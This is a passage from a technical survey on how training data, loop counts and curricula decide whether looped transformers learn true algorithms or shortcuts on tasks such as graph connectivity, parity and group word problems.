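To justify keeping the weights at the switch, Gong and colleagues proved that the gradients of the unlooped and looped models never point in opposing directions for the query and key matrices. The proof covers a single layer of linear attention under further assumptions. In larger GPT-2-style models, trained on parity, addition and three other tasks, accuracy dropped sharply at the switch and then recovered. The final models handled longer inputs about as well as models looped throughout, and better than models that never looped. SHIFT is a plausible way to save computation, but its success is weak evidence for the valley theory,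 since unlooped training steps take less computation whatever the shape of the loss landscape.

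## Choosing training data: algorithm or shortcut on graph connectivity

Training data can determine whether a transformer learns an algorithm or a shortcut, even when the architecture stays the same. Ye and colleagues analyzed this in detail for graph connectivity. Their models do not loop, since each layer has its own weights, but much of the analysis concerns what one attention layer can do.

### The task and the failure

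A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. Two nodes are connected if a path of edges leads from one to the other, and their distance is the number of edges on the shortest such path. The diameter is the largest distance between any two connected nodes. A chain of ten nodes has diameter 9, and so does a graph made of two separate ten-node chains. (Many textbooks give a graph in several pieces an infinite diameter, but Ye and colleagues ignore unconnected pairs.)

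The input is the adjacency matrix A, whose entry for nodes i and j is 1 if they share an edge or if i = j, and 0 otherwise. The model must output a matrix of the same size that marks every connected pair. Multiplying A by itself repeatedly solves the task. The entry of Aᵏ for i and j counts the walks of k steps between them, where a step may stay in place. Once k is at least the diameter, the positive entries of Aᵏ are exactly the connected pairs.

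Ye and colleagues used a billion random graphs, each only once, to train the two-layer models that solved new random graphs but failed on pairs of ten-node chains. Every training graph had 20 nodes, and each pair of nodes had an edge with probability 0.08, so a node had about 1.5 neighbours on average. The models also scored close to zero on two ten-node cliques, groups in which every node has an edge to every other. The measure is strict, since a graph counts as correct only if all 400 entries are right, but cliques have a diameter of only 1. Neither an extensive search over training settings nor more layers fixed the problem.

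### Why each layer can triple the reach

For their proofs, Ye and colleagues use a simplified transformer that has only attention layers and no softmax. Its state h starts as the identity matrix I placed beside A, so row i lists node i and its neighbours. Each layer computes

(1/n) ReLU(h W hᵀ) h

and appends the result to the state. Here n is the number of nodes, W holds the layer's weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

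Suppose W is the identity matrix. The product hhᵀ then compares the lists of every pair of nodes and gives a positive score to any two lists with a node in common. Each node copies the lists of the nodes it matches. On a chain with nodes 0 to 9, node 0 reaches the far end in two layers:

1. At the start, node 0 lists nodes 0 and 1. Node 2 also lists node 1, so node 0 copies node 2's list, which includes node 3.
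2. Node 0 now lists nodes 0 to 3, and node 6 lists nodes 3 to 9. They have node 3 in common, so node 0 copies node 6's list and reaches node 9.

If every list covers m steps, two lists can overlap when their nodes are up to 2m steps apart, and copying adds another m steps, so the reach triples in each layer. With L layers, the model is right on every graph of diameter up to 3^L, which is 3, 9 or 27 for one, two or three layers. Ye and colleagues call this limit the model's capacity.

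They also proved that no non-negative weights can do better, because any such model fails on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1. If the weights give a positive score to an unconnected pair in some graph, one can copy the few nodes and edges responsible into a new graph and add a separate chain of 3^L + 1 edges. Without negative weights, nothing can cancel the false score, so the model gets the new graph wrong. If the weights never produce a false score, the model's reach can at most triple per layer, so it misses the connection between the ends of a chain of that length. For two layers, the proof needs at least 23 nodes to fit these pieces.

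Trained models had the same limit, although training allowed negative weights. A two-layer model trained on 24-node graphs and a three-layer model trained on 64-node graphs were at least 99 percent accurate on connected pairs up to distance 3^L, but unreliable on more distant ones. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of distance 9.

These results fit *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, which proves that a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the graph's size is necessary and sufficient for connectivity. *What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?* (Petersen, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2026) claims instead that following k edges takes on the order of k layers, even when every node can attend to every other. Its proof sketch assumes that one layer can collect information only from direct neighbours.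 Matching lists is a counterexample, because it links nodes that share a neighbour but have no edge between them.

### Two parts of the weights

Renumbering the nodes of a graph renumbers the correct answer in the same way, and a random graph is equally likely under any numbering. Ye and colleagues proved that if a model respects this symmetry in every layer, treating all nodes alike, and its weights are non-negative, then each node-by-node block of W has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. The block can be written as aI + bJ, where J is a matrix of ones. Models that started from random weights, with no such constraint, also ended up close to this form.

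The two terms do different things. If the layer compares two adjacency lists, the scores are

A(aI + bJ)A = aA² + b ddᵀ,

where dᵢ is the number of neighbours of node i plus one, because each node also lists itself. The score for nodes i and j is therefore

a × (number of two-step walks between i and j) + b × dᵢdⱼ.

The first term is positive only for pairs of nodes at most two steps apart. Later layers build higher powers of A from it, which is the intended algorithm. The second term depends only on the nodes' degrees (how many neighbours each has) and is positive for every pair, connected or not.

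Degrees help predict connectivity on random graphs, because nodes with many neighbours tend to belong to the same large piece. But on two ten-node cliques, every node has d = 10, so the degree term is 100b for every pair. On two ten-node chains, the degree term is 2 × 2 × b = 4b for the two ends of one chain, which are connected, and 9b for inner nodes of different chains, which are not. In both cases, no cutoff on the degree term can separate connected from unconnected pairs.

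### How the training graphs set the balance

The model converts a score z into a probability φ = 1 − e^(−αz) that the pair is connected, where α is a positive constant. The cross-entropy loss pushes z down with constant strength α for an unconnected pair and up with strength α(1 − φ)/φ for a connected one. The upward push is 99 times the downward one when φ is 0.01, equal to it when φ is 0.5, and about a hundredth of it when φ is 0.99.

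Adding up these pushes gives the gradient of the loss with respect to b, which is proportional to

E[Σ Dᵢⱼ over unconnected pairs − Σ Dᵢⱼ(1 − φᵢⱼ)/φᵢⱼ over connected pairs].

Dᵢⱼ measures how quickly the score for i and j rises with b, and it is never negative. Gradient descent lowers b when the whole expression is positive.

Training then goes through two phases. Early on, φ is small for most pairs, so connected pairs dominate and both a and b grow. In a one-layer model trained on eight-node graphs, this phase took about 200 of 10,000 steps. By then the model predicted the easy connected pairs with high confidence, so those pairs pushed a and b up much less. In the second phase, unconnected pairs still push b down, so b shrinks unless something else counteracts them.

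Connected pairs beyond the model's capacity do exactly that. The local term gives them no score however large a becomes, so φ stays near zero and each of them keeps a very strong upward push on b. If the whole graph is connected, it has no unconnected pairs to push b back down, and the loss rewards counting degrees. When b is zero, the effect of each kind of graph is as follows:

| Training graph | Effect on the local part (a) | Effect on the degree part (b) |
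|---|---|---|
| Connected, within capacity | Raises it until the model is confident | Raises it, but the push fades as the local part succeeds |
| In several pieces, within capacity | Raises it until the model is confident | Lowers it once false connections cost more than missed ones |
| Connected, beyond capacity | Raises it, using only the nearer pairs | Raises it strongly, because the local part cannot reach the distant pairs |
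| In several pieces, beyond capacity | Raises it, using only the nearer pairs | Depends on the balance between distant and unconnected pairs |

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Ye and colleagues prove convergence for the simplified transformer under these conditions:

- The training graphs are random, some of them are in several pieces, and the loss is the population loss plus a penalty on large weights.
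- The weights start non-negative and in the two-part form, and after each step training resets any negative weight to zero.
- The step size is small enough.

Training then approaches points where, to first order, no small permitted change in the weights would lower the loss. After K steps, at least one visited point satisfies this condition up to a squared error of order 1/K. The theorem does not rule out several such points or guarantee that training finds the lowest loss.

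A second result is that b is zero at any such point where unconnected pairs push b down more strongly than connected pairs push it up. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the condition concerns the trained weights and cannot be checked from the data alone. The analysis of individual graphs does link the pushes to the data, but only when b is already zero. A zero b also only rules out false connections, and the model still needs suitable local weights to reach distance 3^L. The theory therefore explains which way different graphs push the weights, but experiments are needed to show whether filtering the graphs works.

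### Filtering the training graphs

The remedy is therefore to train only on graphs within the model's capacity. Ye and colleagues measured each part's share of the squared size of the weights in the one-layer model, whose capacity is 3. Removing graphs with a diameter above 3 raised the local part's share to nearly 100 percent and stopped the degree part from growing.

Removing too many graphs also does harm. Ye and colleagues varied the largest diameter in the training data and tested the one-layer models on pairs of short chains:

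| Largest training diameter | Result on pairs of chains |
|---|---|
| 2 | Solved the shorter chains but failed on the longer ones |
| 3 | Did well on both |
| 4 | Struggled on both |

The first result probably occurs because graphs of diameter 2 do not require the whole mechanism. A node can find its neighbours by matching its own label against other nodes' lists, and copying those neighbours' lists lets it reach nodes two edges away. To reach nodes three edges away, it must match two neighbour lists. As in Shaw and colleagues' parity experiments, training does not determine steps that the data never require. A trainer should therefore remove graphs beyond the limit but keep those exactly at it.

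The filter can let through a few graphs beyond capacity. When Ye and colleagues mixed in a small proportion of them, the one-layer model still got every pair of chains right, as long as the local part held more than about 90 percent of the squared weights. A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose the local part determines the prediction for all the nearer pairs, and the degree part gives every remaining pair the same score. The loss is lowest when φ equals the fraction of those remaining pairs that are connected. If that fraction is 5 percent, the model assigns them all a probability of 0.05, and a cutoff of one half still classifies the unconnected pairs correctly. Real degree scores differ between pairs, so finding the safe proportion requires experiments.

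The remedy also worked on standard transformers. In these experiments, they too used attention without softmax, but they also had feed-forward layers and normalization. Ye and colleagues repeated the original two-layer experiment and changed only the data, training on 20-node graphs with a diameter of at most 9. The new models generalized to pairs of ten-node chains and pairs of cliques. This is good evidence that the data caused the original failure, though success on two families of graphs does not prove that the models multiply matrices internally.

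Training graphs that exceed a model's capacity cannot explain every failure. A three-layer model has a capacity of 27, and no 20-node graph has a diameter above 19, so none of the training graphs exceeded its capacity. But the deeper models that Ye and colleagues trained on unfiltered data also failed. The lack of graphs near the capacity limit may be the cause, but the experiments that varied the largest diameter used only one-layer models.

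A model can learn the true rule even when most of its training examples fit a shortcut. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), 90 percent of the training examples in a small synthetic task agreed with a shortcut. One-layer models stayed on the shortcut, but two-layer models learned the true rule, while balanced data appeared insufficient. The proposed explanation is that the gradients from the majority vanish once the shortcut fits them, so the exceptions drive further learning. In both this account and Ye and colleagues' analysis, the outcome depends on which solution can fix the remaining errors. The outcome differs in Ye and colleagues' analysis because those errors are on graphs the algorithm cannot solve.

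Changing the architecture might also discourage degree counting. Petersen and colleagues let each node attend only to itself and its neighbours in a graph of facts about films. This raised accuracy from 12.9 to 85.4 percent on questions that required following three edges. Such a mask would prevent a layer from comparing the degrees of distant nodes, although they did not test this on connectivity. However, each layer extends a node's reach by only one edge.

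### Training on written search steps

Training examples within the model's reach also matter when a transformer writes out its steps. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, gave a one-layer model two directed chains and a starting node, and asked for the last node of the chain containing the start. The model wrote one node at a time, and training rewarded it only for the right final node. They proved that if enough examples start near the end of the chain, the model learns to follow the chain step by step and can then handle starts further away. As the share of these easy examples goes to zero, even exponentially long training hardly changes the model's behaviour. The hard examples give almost no training signal here, whereas in Ye and colleagues' task they push the model towards a shortcut.

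Ma and Sojoudi need much less variety in their training graphs because their depth-first search traces label every move. All the traces come from one graph shape, a short path leading to a hub with several children, with the nodes renumbered in every possible way. Their weight matrices have the same two-part form as Ye and colleagues', and one of the off-diagonal values again multiplies a node's degree (here, the number of edges leading into it). Training drives that value to zero early on without any filtering by diameter. A natural explanation is that each labelled move follows a single edge, forwards or backwards, so no training step spans more edges than the model can handle.

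In their main experiment, with 16 nodes and eight children at the hub, the model eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test situations, taken from 300 random graphs. The theorem covers every directed graph with the same number of nodes, but it assumes that the first layer is fixed, that only the query and key matrices of the second layer change, and that training starts in the two-part form. The diagonal values in two of the four trained matrices must also start higher than the other values. From a completely uniform start, the part of the model that handles backtracking may never become active.

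The depth conditions also differ. Two layers are enough for depth-first search at any distance, because the model writes down each move and continues from there. Ma and Sojoudi proved that the size of a one-layer model (heads times width times precision) must grow at least with the square of the number of nodes, while two layers need only slightly more than linear growth.

With more layers, the model can look ahead before each move. A hand-built model with k layers, for k of at least 3, can check whether a move leads towards a target up to 1 + 2^(k−3) edges away. Six layers give a range of nine edges, which Ye and colleagues' construction covers in two. Part of the difference is overhead for the search itself, but the range also doubles per layer instead of tripling. Ye and colleagues' matching trick relies on the fact that, in an undirected graph, two nodes that can reach a common node must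 be connected. This fails when edges have directions, because two nodes can both lead to a third without any path between them. The arrow task also has directed edges, so the factor of three does not automatically apply to it.

### What carries over to loops

The layers of Ye and colleagues' simplified transformer can't share weights as they are, because each layer doubles the width of the state. With 20 nodes, the first layer's weight matrix is 40 × 40 and the second's is 80 × 80. Yang and colleagues avoid this in their looped connectivity model by replacing the state at every loop instead of appending to it. Each loop still triples the reach, so a one-layer block looped T times can cover distances up to 3^T. By the same reasoning, a block of L layers could cover distances up to 3^(L × T).

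The cutoff for a looped model's training graphs therefore depends on both the block and the loop count. With a one-layer block of this kind and T_train = 2, a trainer would keep graphs with a diameter of up to 9 and include some with a diameter of exactly 9. With T_train = 3, the limit would be 27. Other blocks may have a different reach, which a trainer can find by plotting a trained model's accuracy on connected pairs against their distance, as Ye and colleagues did, and looking for the distance at which accuracy drops.

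Weight tying makes a leftover shortcut more serious. An untied model could confine degree counting to one layer, but a looped model with a positive b repeats it at every loop, and later loops spread the resulting false connections. Yang and colleagues prove that training their looped model on final answers leaves a similar component that ignores the graph whenever T_train loops do not fully resolve the training graphs. In their model, this can happen even when every connected pair is within reach, because a low loss also requires the numerical values to settle.

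## Setting the number of loops during training

The loop count affects which training graphs a model can solve. With final-answer supervision, it also determines how soon the model must have the answer and whether the answer must stay correct in later loops, because the loss covers only the outputs at the loops the trainer picks.

### The same count for every input

The simplest schedule runs every input for T_train loops and computes the loss on the last output. Kohli and colleagues, in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tried every loop count from 1 to 8 with a four-layer block on questions that chain memorized facts. They added chains one hop longer each time the model correctly answered 95 percent of held-out questions at the current length. Training reached 13 hops with six loops and 16 hops with seven or eight.

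With extra loops at test time, the model trained with six loops reached 17 hops and the model trained with eight reached 24. Models trained with four loops or fewer gained nothing from extra loops, so a small T_train can limit a model even when it runs more loops at test time.

These models all began training with each layer's output at zero. With ordinary random starting weights, results varied much more. Of five seeds trained with five loops, two kept their answers stable over more loops, but only one of those two could solve longer chains. The other three seeds solved some longer chains and then lost accuracy with further loops.

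### A count matched to the length

Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, gave longer inputs more loops. Their method suits tasks that a model can solve by repeating one simple operation a known number of times, T(n), on an input of length n. Training goes as follows:

1. Work out T(n) from a known procedure for the task.
2. Draw a random length below 20 and a random input of that length.
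3. Apply the block T(n) times, re-injecting the input at every loop.
4. Compute the loss on the whole output after loop T(n) only, and update the weights.

For parity, the operation moves every bit one place to the right and combines the bit that lands on the answer position with the running parity there. The string 101 takes three loops, and the answer position holds 1, then 1, then 0.

The labels don't include running parities, but the same block must give the right answer for a seven-bit string after seven loops and for an eight-bit string after eight. Processing one bit per loop meets all these requirements.

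Over five seeds, the parity models stayed nearly perfect on strings of more than 40 bits. On addition and copying, the looped models were almost perfect at ten positions beyond the training lengths, where ordinary transformers failed. Models with a fixed loop count generally did worse than those with a matched one. However, the trainer must know T(n) beforehand, which means knowing how many steps the intended algorithm takes.

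At test time, the user can run T(n) loops again, or run many loops and take the output from the loop where the model is most confident. For single inputs, the confidence rule worked well on addition and copying, where the answer stayed the same for some loops after the model first produced it. It worked less well on parity, where the answer did not settle. The shifting procedure would keep its answer, because only zeros arrive after the last bit, so the trained parity models probably use a slightly different procedure.

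### A window of late loops

In their 2023 regression experiments, Yang and colleagues wanted the answer to stay right however long the model runs. They spread the loss over several loops:

1. Choose a loop count T_train and a window of w loops.
2. Start from a state of zeros and run T_train loops, adding the prompt each time.
3. Average the squared error of the outputs from the last w loops, and update the weights.

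With T_train = 20 and w = 15, the output must be accurate from loop 6 to loop 20. A model can achieve this by converging quickly to a solution and staying there.

Yang and colleagues compared loop counts from 12 to 50 and windows of 5, 10 and 15. With too few training loops, the error grew again once the model ran for more than T_train loops. With more training loops, the model reached a stable answer, although beyond a certain count it converged more slowly. Short windows gave larger errors, and long ones could make training unstable.

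Yang and colleagues chose 20 loops and a window of 15 for linear regression. Decision trees needed 70 loops and the same window, while small neural networks needed 12 loops and a window of 5, for reasons they could not explain. Raising T_train gradually during training helped slightly on decision trees and made little difference elsewhere. The confidence intervals cover different test prompts, not different training runs, so they don't measure variation across seeds.

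A window that starts too early can conflict with a step-by-step procedure. With the regression settings, a model would have to finish a 12-hop walk in the arrow task by loop 6, which is impossible at one hop per loop. A trainer who wants that procedure should start the window only after the model has had enough loops to finish the longest walk.

### A random starting point

Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, trained models to make progress from states they had already reached. They call the method progressive loss:

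1. Run the model for a random number of loops without recording gradients.
2. Continue from that state for a random number of further loops.
3. Compute the loss on the resulting output, and send gradients back only through the further loops.
4. Combine this loss with the ordinary one after the full number of loops.

The networks were convolutional, so each layer passed information only between nearby positions. They were trained on 32-bit prefix parity and tested on 512-bit strings. With random starting points, the networks solved 97.12 percent of the test strings on average, compared with 90.27 percent when training always started from the input. Networks trained without progressive loss also needed about twice as many loops. Re-injection mattered far more, since no network without it solved more than a handful of the 512-bit strings.

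### A random count unrelated to the input

All the choices so far require some idea of how many loops a problem needs. Kohli and colleagues also tested a schedule that ignores the input:

1. For each batch, draw a number from a Poisson distribution with mean 4.
2. Raise it to 2 if it is lower, or cut it to 8 if it is higher.
3. Run the whole batch for that many loops and compute the loss on the last output.

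About 24 percent of batches get two loops and only 5 percent get eight. The average is about 4.1.

With this schedule, models learned training chains of up to 22 hops, compared with 16 for a fixed count of eight loops, and three seeds gave broadly similar results. But when all the models trained on chains of up to 12 hops, the random schedule and the fixed count of eight both reached 19 hops with extra loops at test time. Random loop counts therefore seem to help models learn longer training chains, but not extrapolate further from the same data.

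Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, asked whether training with random loop counts also makes models answer in fewer loops. Results from the models that Kohli and colleagues released suggest it does. On 12-hop chains, the random-count model reached 80 percent accuracy at loop 5 and the fixed six-loop model at loop 6. But the random-count model had trained on chains of up to 22 hops and the fixed one on at most 13, so Massoli and colleagues retrained each kind of model with three seeds and compared them after the same 13-hop stage. In the table, "solved" means 80 percent accuracy.

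| | Fixed, six loops | Random, after 13 hops | Random, after 19 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training epochs | 788–2,051 | 3,168–4,237 | 3,727–4,402 |
| Loops to solve 13-hop chains | 6 | 7 | 5 or 6 |
| Longest chain solved within ten loops | 14–17 hops | 16–17 hops | 24–25 hops |

On matched data, models trained with random loop counts needed at most one fewer loop on chains of two to six hops and up to one more on chains of 11 to 13. They also took more than one and a half times as many epochs to reach that stage. The same seeds became faster after training on 19-hop chains, but by then they had trained both on longer chains and for longer, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

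### Learning when to stop

When T always equals n, the model gets feedback on each input at only one loop count, and it may come to depend on that count. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained Fan and colleagues' design on binary addition with 32 seeds. Runs that did equally well at the training lengths differed widely on longer inputs. The variation remained when they fixed either the starting weights or the order of the data.

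A simple remedy is to draw T at random between n − 5 and n + 5, within limits of 1 and 20. Kuo and colleagues also developed RL-Halting, which learns how to draw it:

1. After each loop, average the state over all positions and feed the result to a single linear layer, which outputs the probability of stopping there.
2. Draw one stopping loop for each input from these probabilities, with loop 20 as the limit.
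3. Compute the loss at that loop only, and use it to update the block.
4. Update the stopping layer with a reinforcement-learning rule that makes the drawn loop more likely if its loss beat the recent average. A small bonus for randomness keeps the choice from becoming certain too early.

Suppose the stopping probabilities at the first three loops are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The model then stops at loop 1 with probability 0.1, at loop 2 with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and at loop 3 with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315. At test time it uses the most probable loop among the first 30.

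The table gives the percentage of fully correct outputs at lengths 20 to 60, after training on lengths below 20. Each schedule uses its own stopping rule. The brackets show the standard deviation across seeds, in percentage points, when the evaluator instead picks the best loop for every input. The addition results cover 32 seeds and the others 18.

| Task | Always 20 loops | T = n | T = n ± 5 | RL-Halting |
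|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 17.8 (7.4) | 14.3 (9.9) | 29.6 (5.9) | 39.2 (2.7) |
| Nested brackets | 51.8 (23.8) | 34.2 (33.3) | 85.4 (18.7) | 93.2 (3.6) |
| Listing the distinct symbols | 24.4 (34.0) | 64.5 (17.5) | 68.8 (9.3) | 77.5 (3.3) |
| Copying | 33.0 (27.7) | 43.8 (13.2) | 54.4 (8.5) | 41.3 (2.7) |

Both random schedules reduced the variation between seeds on every task, but consistency didn't guarantee better results. On copying, RL-Halting produced much the same result in every run, and that result was worse than with the simple random window.

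Feedback at several neighbouring loop counts, rather than the randomness itself, seems to stabilize training. On addition, when Kuo and colleagues averaged the loss over all the loops from n − 5 to n + 5 instead of drawing one, the standard deviation fell further, to 3.9 points, although accuracy also fell, from 29.6 to 26.2 percent. Too wide a range can hurt, since a window of ten on either side gave lower accuracy than a window of five.

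The matched schedule did much worse here than in Fan and colleagues' experiments. Averaging over lengths up to 60 explains part of the gap, but mean accuracy was below 90 percent even at 25 digits with the best loop for each input. Fan and colleagues raised the maximum training length gradually and ran only five seeds, which may explain some of the rest.

On nested brackets, RL-Halting averaged 93.2 percent at lengths up to 60 while stopping by loop 30. Those models must have handled more than one symbol per loop, although no one had specified how many.

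### Group word problems

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the input a trained model processes in each loop. Their main tasks are group word problems, which include the rearrangement tasks from their comparison of tied and untied layers. A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and any operation can be undone by one in the set. The six ways of rearranging three cards form a group, and the order of operations in it matters. If a swaps the first two cards and b swaps the last two, doing a and then b turns ABC into BAC and then BCA, while doing b first gives ACB and then CAB.

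A word is a list of such operations, and at every position the model must give the combined effect of the operations up to that point. The labels therefore include every intermediate result of the step-by-step procedure, but they don't specify the loop at which each result should appear.

The simplest group has two operations, "flip" and "leave alone", and its word problem is prefix parity. The larger groups were:

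| Group | Operations | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ℤ₆₀ | Adding a number and keeping the remainder after division by 60 | 60 |
| S₄ | All rearrangements of four objects | 24 |
| A₅ | Rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps | 60 |
| S₅ | All rearrangements of five objects | 120 |

A model could solve these problems step by step, combining the running result with one new operation at a time. It could also use a parallel scan, which combines neighbouring operations into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, like the repeated doubling on the arrow task. A parallel scan takes about five rounds for a list of 32 operations.

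Some groups even have a constant-depth shortcut, an exact method that needs the same number of layers at every length. For example, the one-layer method for parity also works for ℤ₆₀ if it divides by 60. S₄ has a more complicated shortcut. A₅ and S₅ have none unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, which theorists generally doubt.

### The computation frontier and its speed

Zhang and colleagues trained looped models on lists of up to 32 operations and checked which positions were correct after each loop. In the models that learned S₄ or A₅, the correct positions formed a stretch at the start of the list, and each loop extended it by roughly the same number of positions. The end of this stretch is the computation frontier, and the number of positions it advances per loop is the frontier speed, v. With v = 2, the first two positions are correct after one loop, the first four after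 two loops, and all 32 after 16 loops.

The training schedule sets this speed. To finish a list of n_train operations in T_train loops, the frontier has to cover n_train/T_train positions per loop, which Zhang and colleagues call the demand. They found that

v ≈ n_train/T_train.

The S₄ models with the smallest block (two layers) followed this rule closely. The last column gives the median share of a 64-operation list that the frontier solved with 2.5 times the scheduled loops.

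| Schedule | Demand | Median speed | Runs | Share of 64 positions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 | 4 | 55% |
| T = n | 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 98% |
| T = n/2 | 2 | 2.00 | 4 | 19% |
| T = n/4 | 4 | 4.00 | 2 | 0% |

Across 23 models and an eightfold range of demand, the speed grew nearly in proportion to the demand. It scaled as the demand to the power 0.98 (95 percent confidence interval ±0.04), so doubling the demand multiplies the speed by about 1.97.

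A successful model must solve positions fast enough to reach the end of the list by the last loop, because unsolved positions keep the loss high. The loss does not penalize finishing early. With T = 2n, the trained models took two loops per position, although a model that solved one position per loop would finish in half the loops.

Training also did not find the faster methods that theory allows. S₄ has a constant-depth shortcut, and a parallel scan would have needed far fewer loops than most of these schedules provided, but the models used neither. They still formed a step-by-step frontier when T grew only with the logarithm of n, a schedule that suits a scan. Learned position vectors, which a scan could use to find the positions to combine, did not change this.

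Zhang and colleagues call the rule a "robust empirical regularity", not a theorem. To prove that training selects the slowest adequate frontier, they would have to find faster solutions that are just as easy to train and show that training avoids them, and they did not search for any. The rule also describes only runs that learn the task. On A₅ with T = n, 8 of 22 seeds learned it, and the rest never got past the second position. When Zhang and colleagues retrained successful models under a different schedule, the frontier's speed moved towards the speed the new schedule required.

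Other experiments fit the same pattern. Sesodia and colleagues found that models on the arrow task make more hops per loop when they have fewer loops. Massoli and colleagues trained models on up to 13 hops. Models with a fixed count of six loops advanced two to three hops per loop, and those with random counts of up to eight averaged 1.7 to 1.9. Completing 13 hops requires an average of 13/6 ≈ 2.2 hops per loop with six loops and 13/8 ≈ 1.6 with eight. After training on 19 hops, which requires 19/8 ≈ 2.4 hops per loop with eight loops, the random-count models advanced two to three. This agreement is only suggestive, because most random-count batches got fewer than eight loops and Massoli and colleagues did not set out to test the rule.

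### Where the speed departs from the demand

On parity, the frontier never moved more slowly than about 1 to 1.5 positions per loop, however many loops the schedule allowed. Zhang and colleagues explain that attention can combine several bits as easily as one, so a slower frontier would be no easier to learn.

When a schedule requires different speeds at different lengths, models learn a compromise. The logarithmic schedule sets the number of loops for a list of n operations to T = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 3. A list of four operations gets five loops, which requires a speed of 0.8 operations per loop, while a list of 32 gets eight loops, which requires a speed of 4. A speed of 4 would be enough for every length, but the median over 16 small S₄ models was 2.00, with a range of 1.86 to 2.42. At a speed of 2, the frontier covers only half of a 32-operation list in eight loops. Small models can learn a speed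 of 4, and did when every length required it. A fixed loop count also requires different speeds if the training lengths vary, so it may lead to a similar compromise.

Speed has a ceiling on large groups. On A₅, demands of 0.5, 1 and 2 gave speeds of 0.48, 1.00 and 1.90, but a demand of 4 gave only about 2.5. To take a step, the model must have learned the result of combining any two operations, which is 576 combinations for S₄, 3,600 for A₅ and 14,400 for S₅. With the standard training, models did not learn S₅ at all.

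ℤ₆₀ departs from the rule in another way. Models trained on ℤ₆₀ matched the demand when they had plenty of loops, but under tight schedules they stopped using the frontier instead of speeding it up.

### Choosing the loop count for a new length

If the speed stays the same on longer inputs, it tells the user how many loops to run. Zhang and colleagues propose stopping at

T = n/v, rounded up,

with v measured at the training lengths. Suppose a model trains on lists of 32 operations with 16 loops, which gives v = 2. A list of 48 then needs 24 loops, and stopping at 16 would leave the last 16 positions unsolved. Measuring v is safer than assuming it, because a measured speed of 1.9 would raise the count to 26.

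Zhang and colleagues tested this on an S₄ model trained with the logarithmic schedule. At length 48, the stopping rule came close to the best accuracy at any loop count. The training schedule did far worse. It allows nine loops at that length, which cover only 18 positions at a speed of two positions per loop. More loops can help even at a length the model has trained on. On 32-operation lists, average accuracy per position in three such models rose from 69 percent with the scheduled eight loops to 97 percent with 16. Running well past the point where the frontier finishes can damage the answer, so the rule also helps decide when to stop.

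Even with enough loops, a model can get long inputs wrong because the frontier breaks down. Zhang and colleagues trained looped transformers on the same 32-bit prefix-parity benchmark as Bansal and colleagues, with T = n. Two of four seeds got at least 96 percent of 128-bit strings entirely right, but none solved any 256-bit strings, whereas the convolutional networks reached 512 bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each position can reach. Convolutions have a short reach, which they say forces the network to work along the string and keeps distant positions from interfering with the frontier, while attention lets every position affect every other.

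## Curricula, warm starts and supervision of intermediate steps

Even with a suitable loop count, a training run can stall on data that other runs learn from. The remedy depends on what the model has already learned. Average accuracy often doesn't show that, so a trainer should track accuracy separately for each position or hop count.

### The seed lottery

Whether a run on A₅ gets past the second position seems to depend on its random seed. With one loop per operation, 8 of the 22 runs that Zhang and colleagues started from scratch got past it, and the proportion was similar on two machines.

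The first position only requires copying an operation, and the second requires combining one pair. From the third position on, the model has to build on a result it computed itself. If a training run gets stuck at two positions, the model has therefore learned to combine operations but not to chain them. On lists of 32, it gets about 8 percent of positions right, including lucky guesses.

These runs already used a curriculum. The training lists grew in stages from at most 4 operations to 32, and within each stage the loss covered only the first four positions before extending to the rest. The simplest further remedy is to start several runs. At a success rate of 8 in 22, five runs would have about a 90 percent chance of producing at least one success.

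Some failures show only on inputs longer than those used in training. On the 32-bit prefix-parity benchmark, all four of Zhang and colleagues' runs with T = n got every 32-bit string entirely right, but two of them got no 64-bit strings right.

The training loss can also be misleading. On the arrow task, Sesodia and colleagues computed it over the whole prompt, including the shuffled arrows, which are largely unpredictable. Once all hop counts had entered training, the loss fell by only 0.03 to 0.07 in the looped runs that solved the task, and by 0.005 to 0.023 in the untied 32-layer runs that failed at the same learning rate. Accuracy at each hop count shows the difference between these runs much more clearly.

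### Pacing a curriculum

A curriculum starts with easy problems and adds harder ones, either on a timetable or when the model passes a test. Sesodia and colleagues used a timetable, training on single hops for the first 7,000 steps and then steadily widening the range until it reached 15 hops at step 30,000. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) raises the maximum input length from 3 to 12, increasing it every 1,000 steps. A timetable keeps adding harder problems even if the model has not learned the easier ones.

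The 95 percent test in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* avoids this. A model that stalls at k hops is never trained on k + 1 hops, so the stage where training stops shows the longest chain it could learn. Massoli and colleagues note that the test covers only the newest hop count, so a trainer should check shorter chains separately. A slow stage may still succeed. One model with random loop counts needed more than 1.3 million steps to learn chains of up to four hops.

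Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, show how a length curriculum can supply intermediate labels indirectly. Their looped models simulate Mealy machines, which read one symbol at a time, change state and output a symbol. The prompt gives the machine's rules and the input symbols. The model loops once per input symbol, and each position can attend only to the rules and to symbols up to its own. For the first five loops, the model therefore processes the first five symbols of a long input exactly as it would process them alone with the same rules. Training on the final answer to the five-symbol input also teaches the model what position 5 should hold after loop 5 of the long one.

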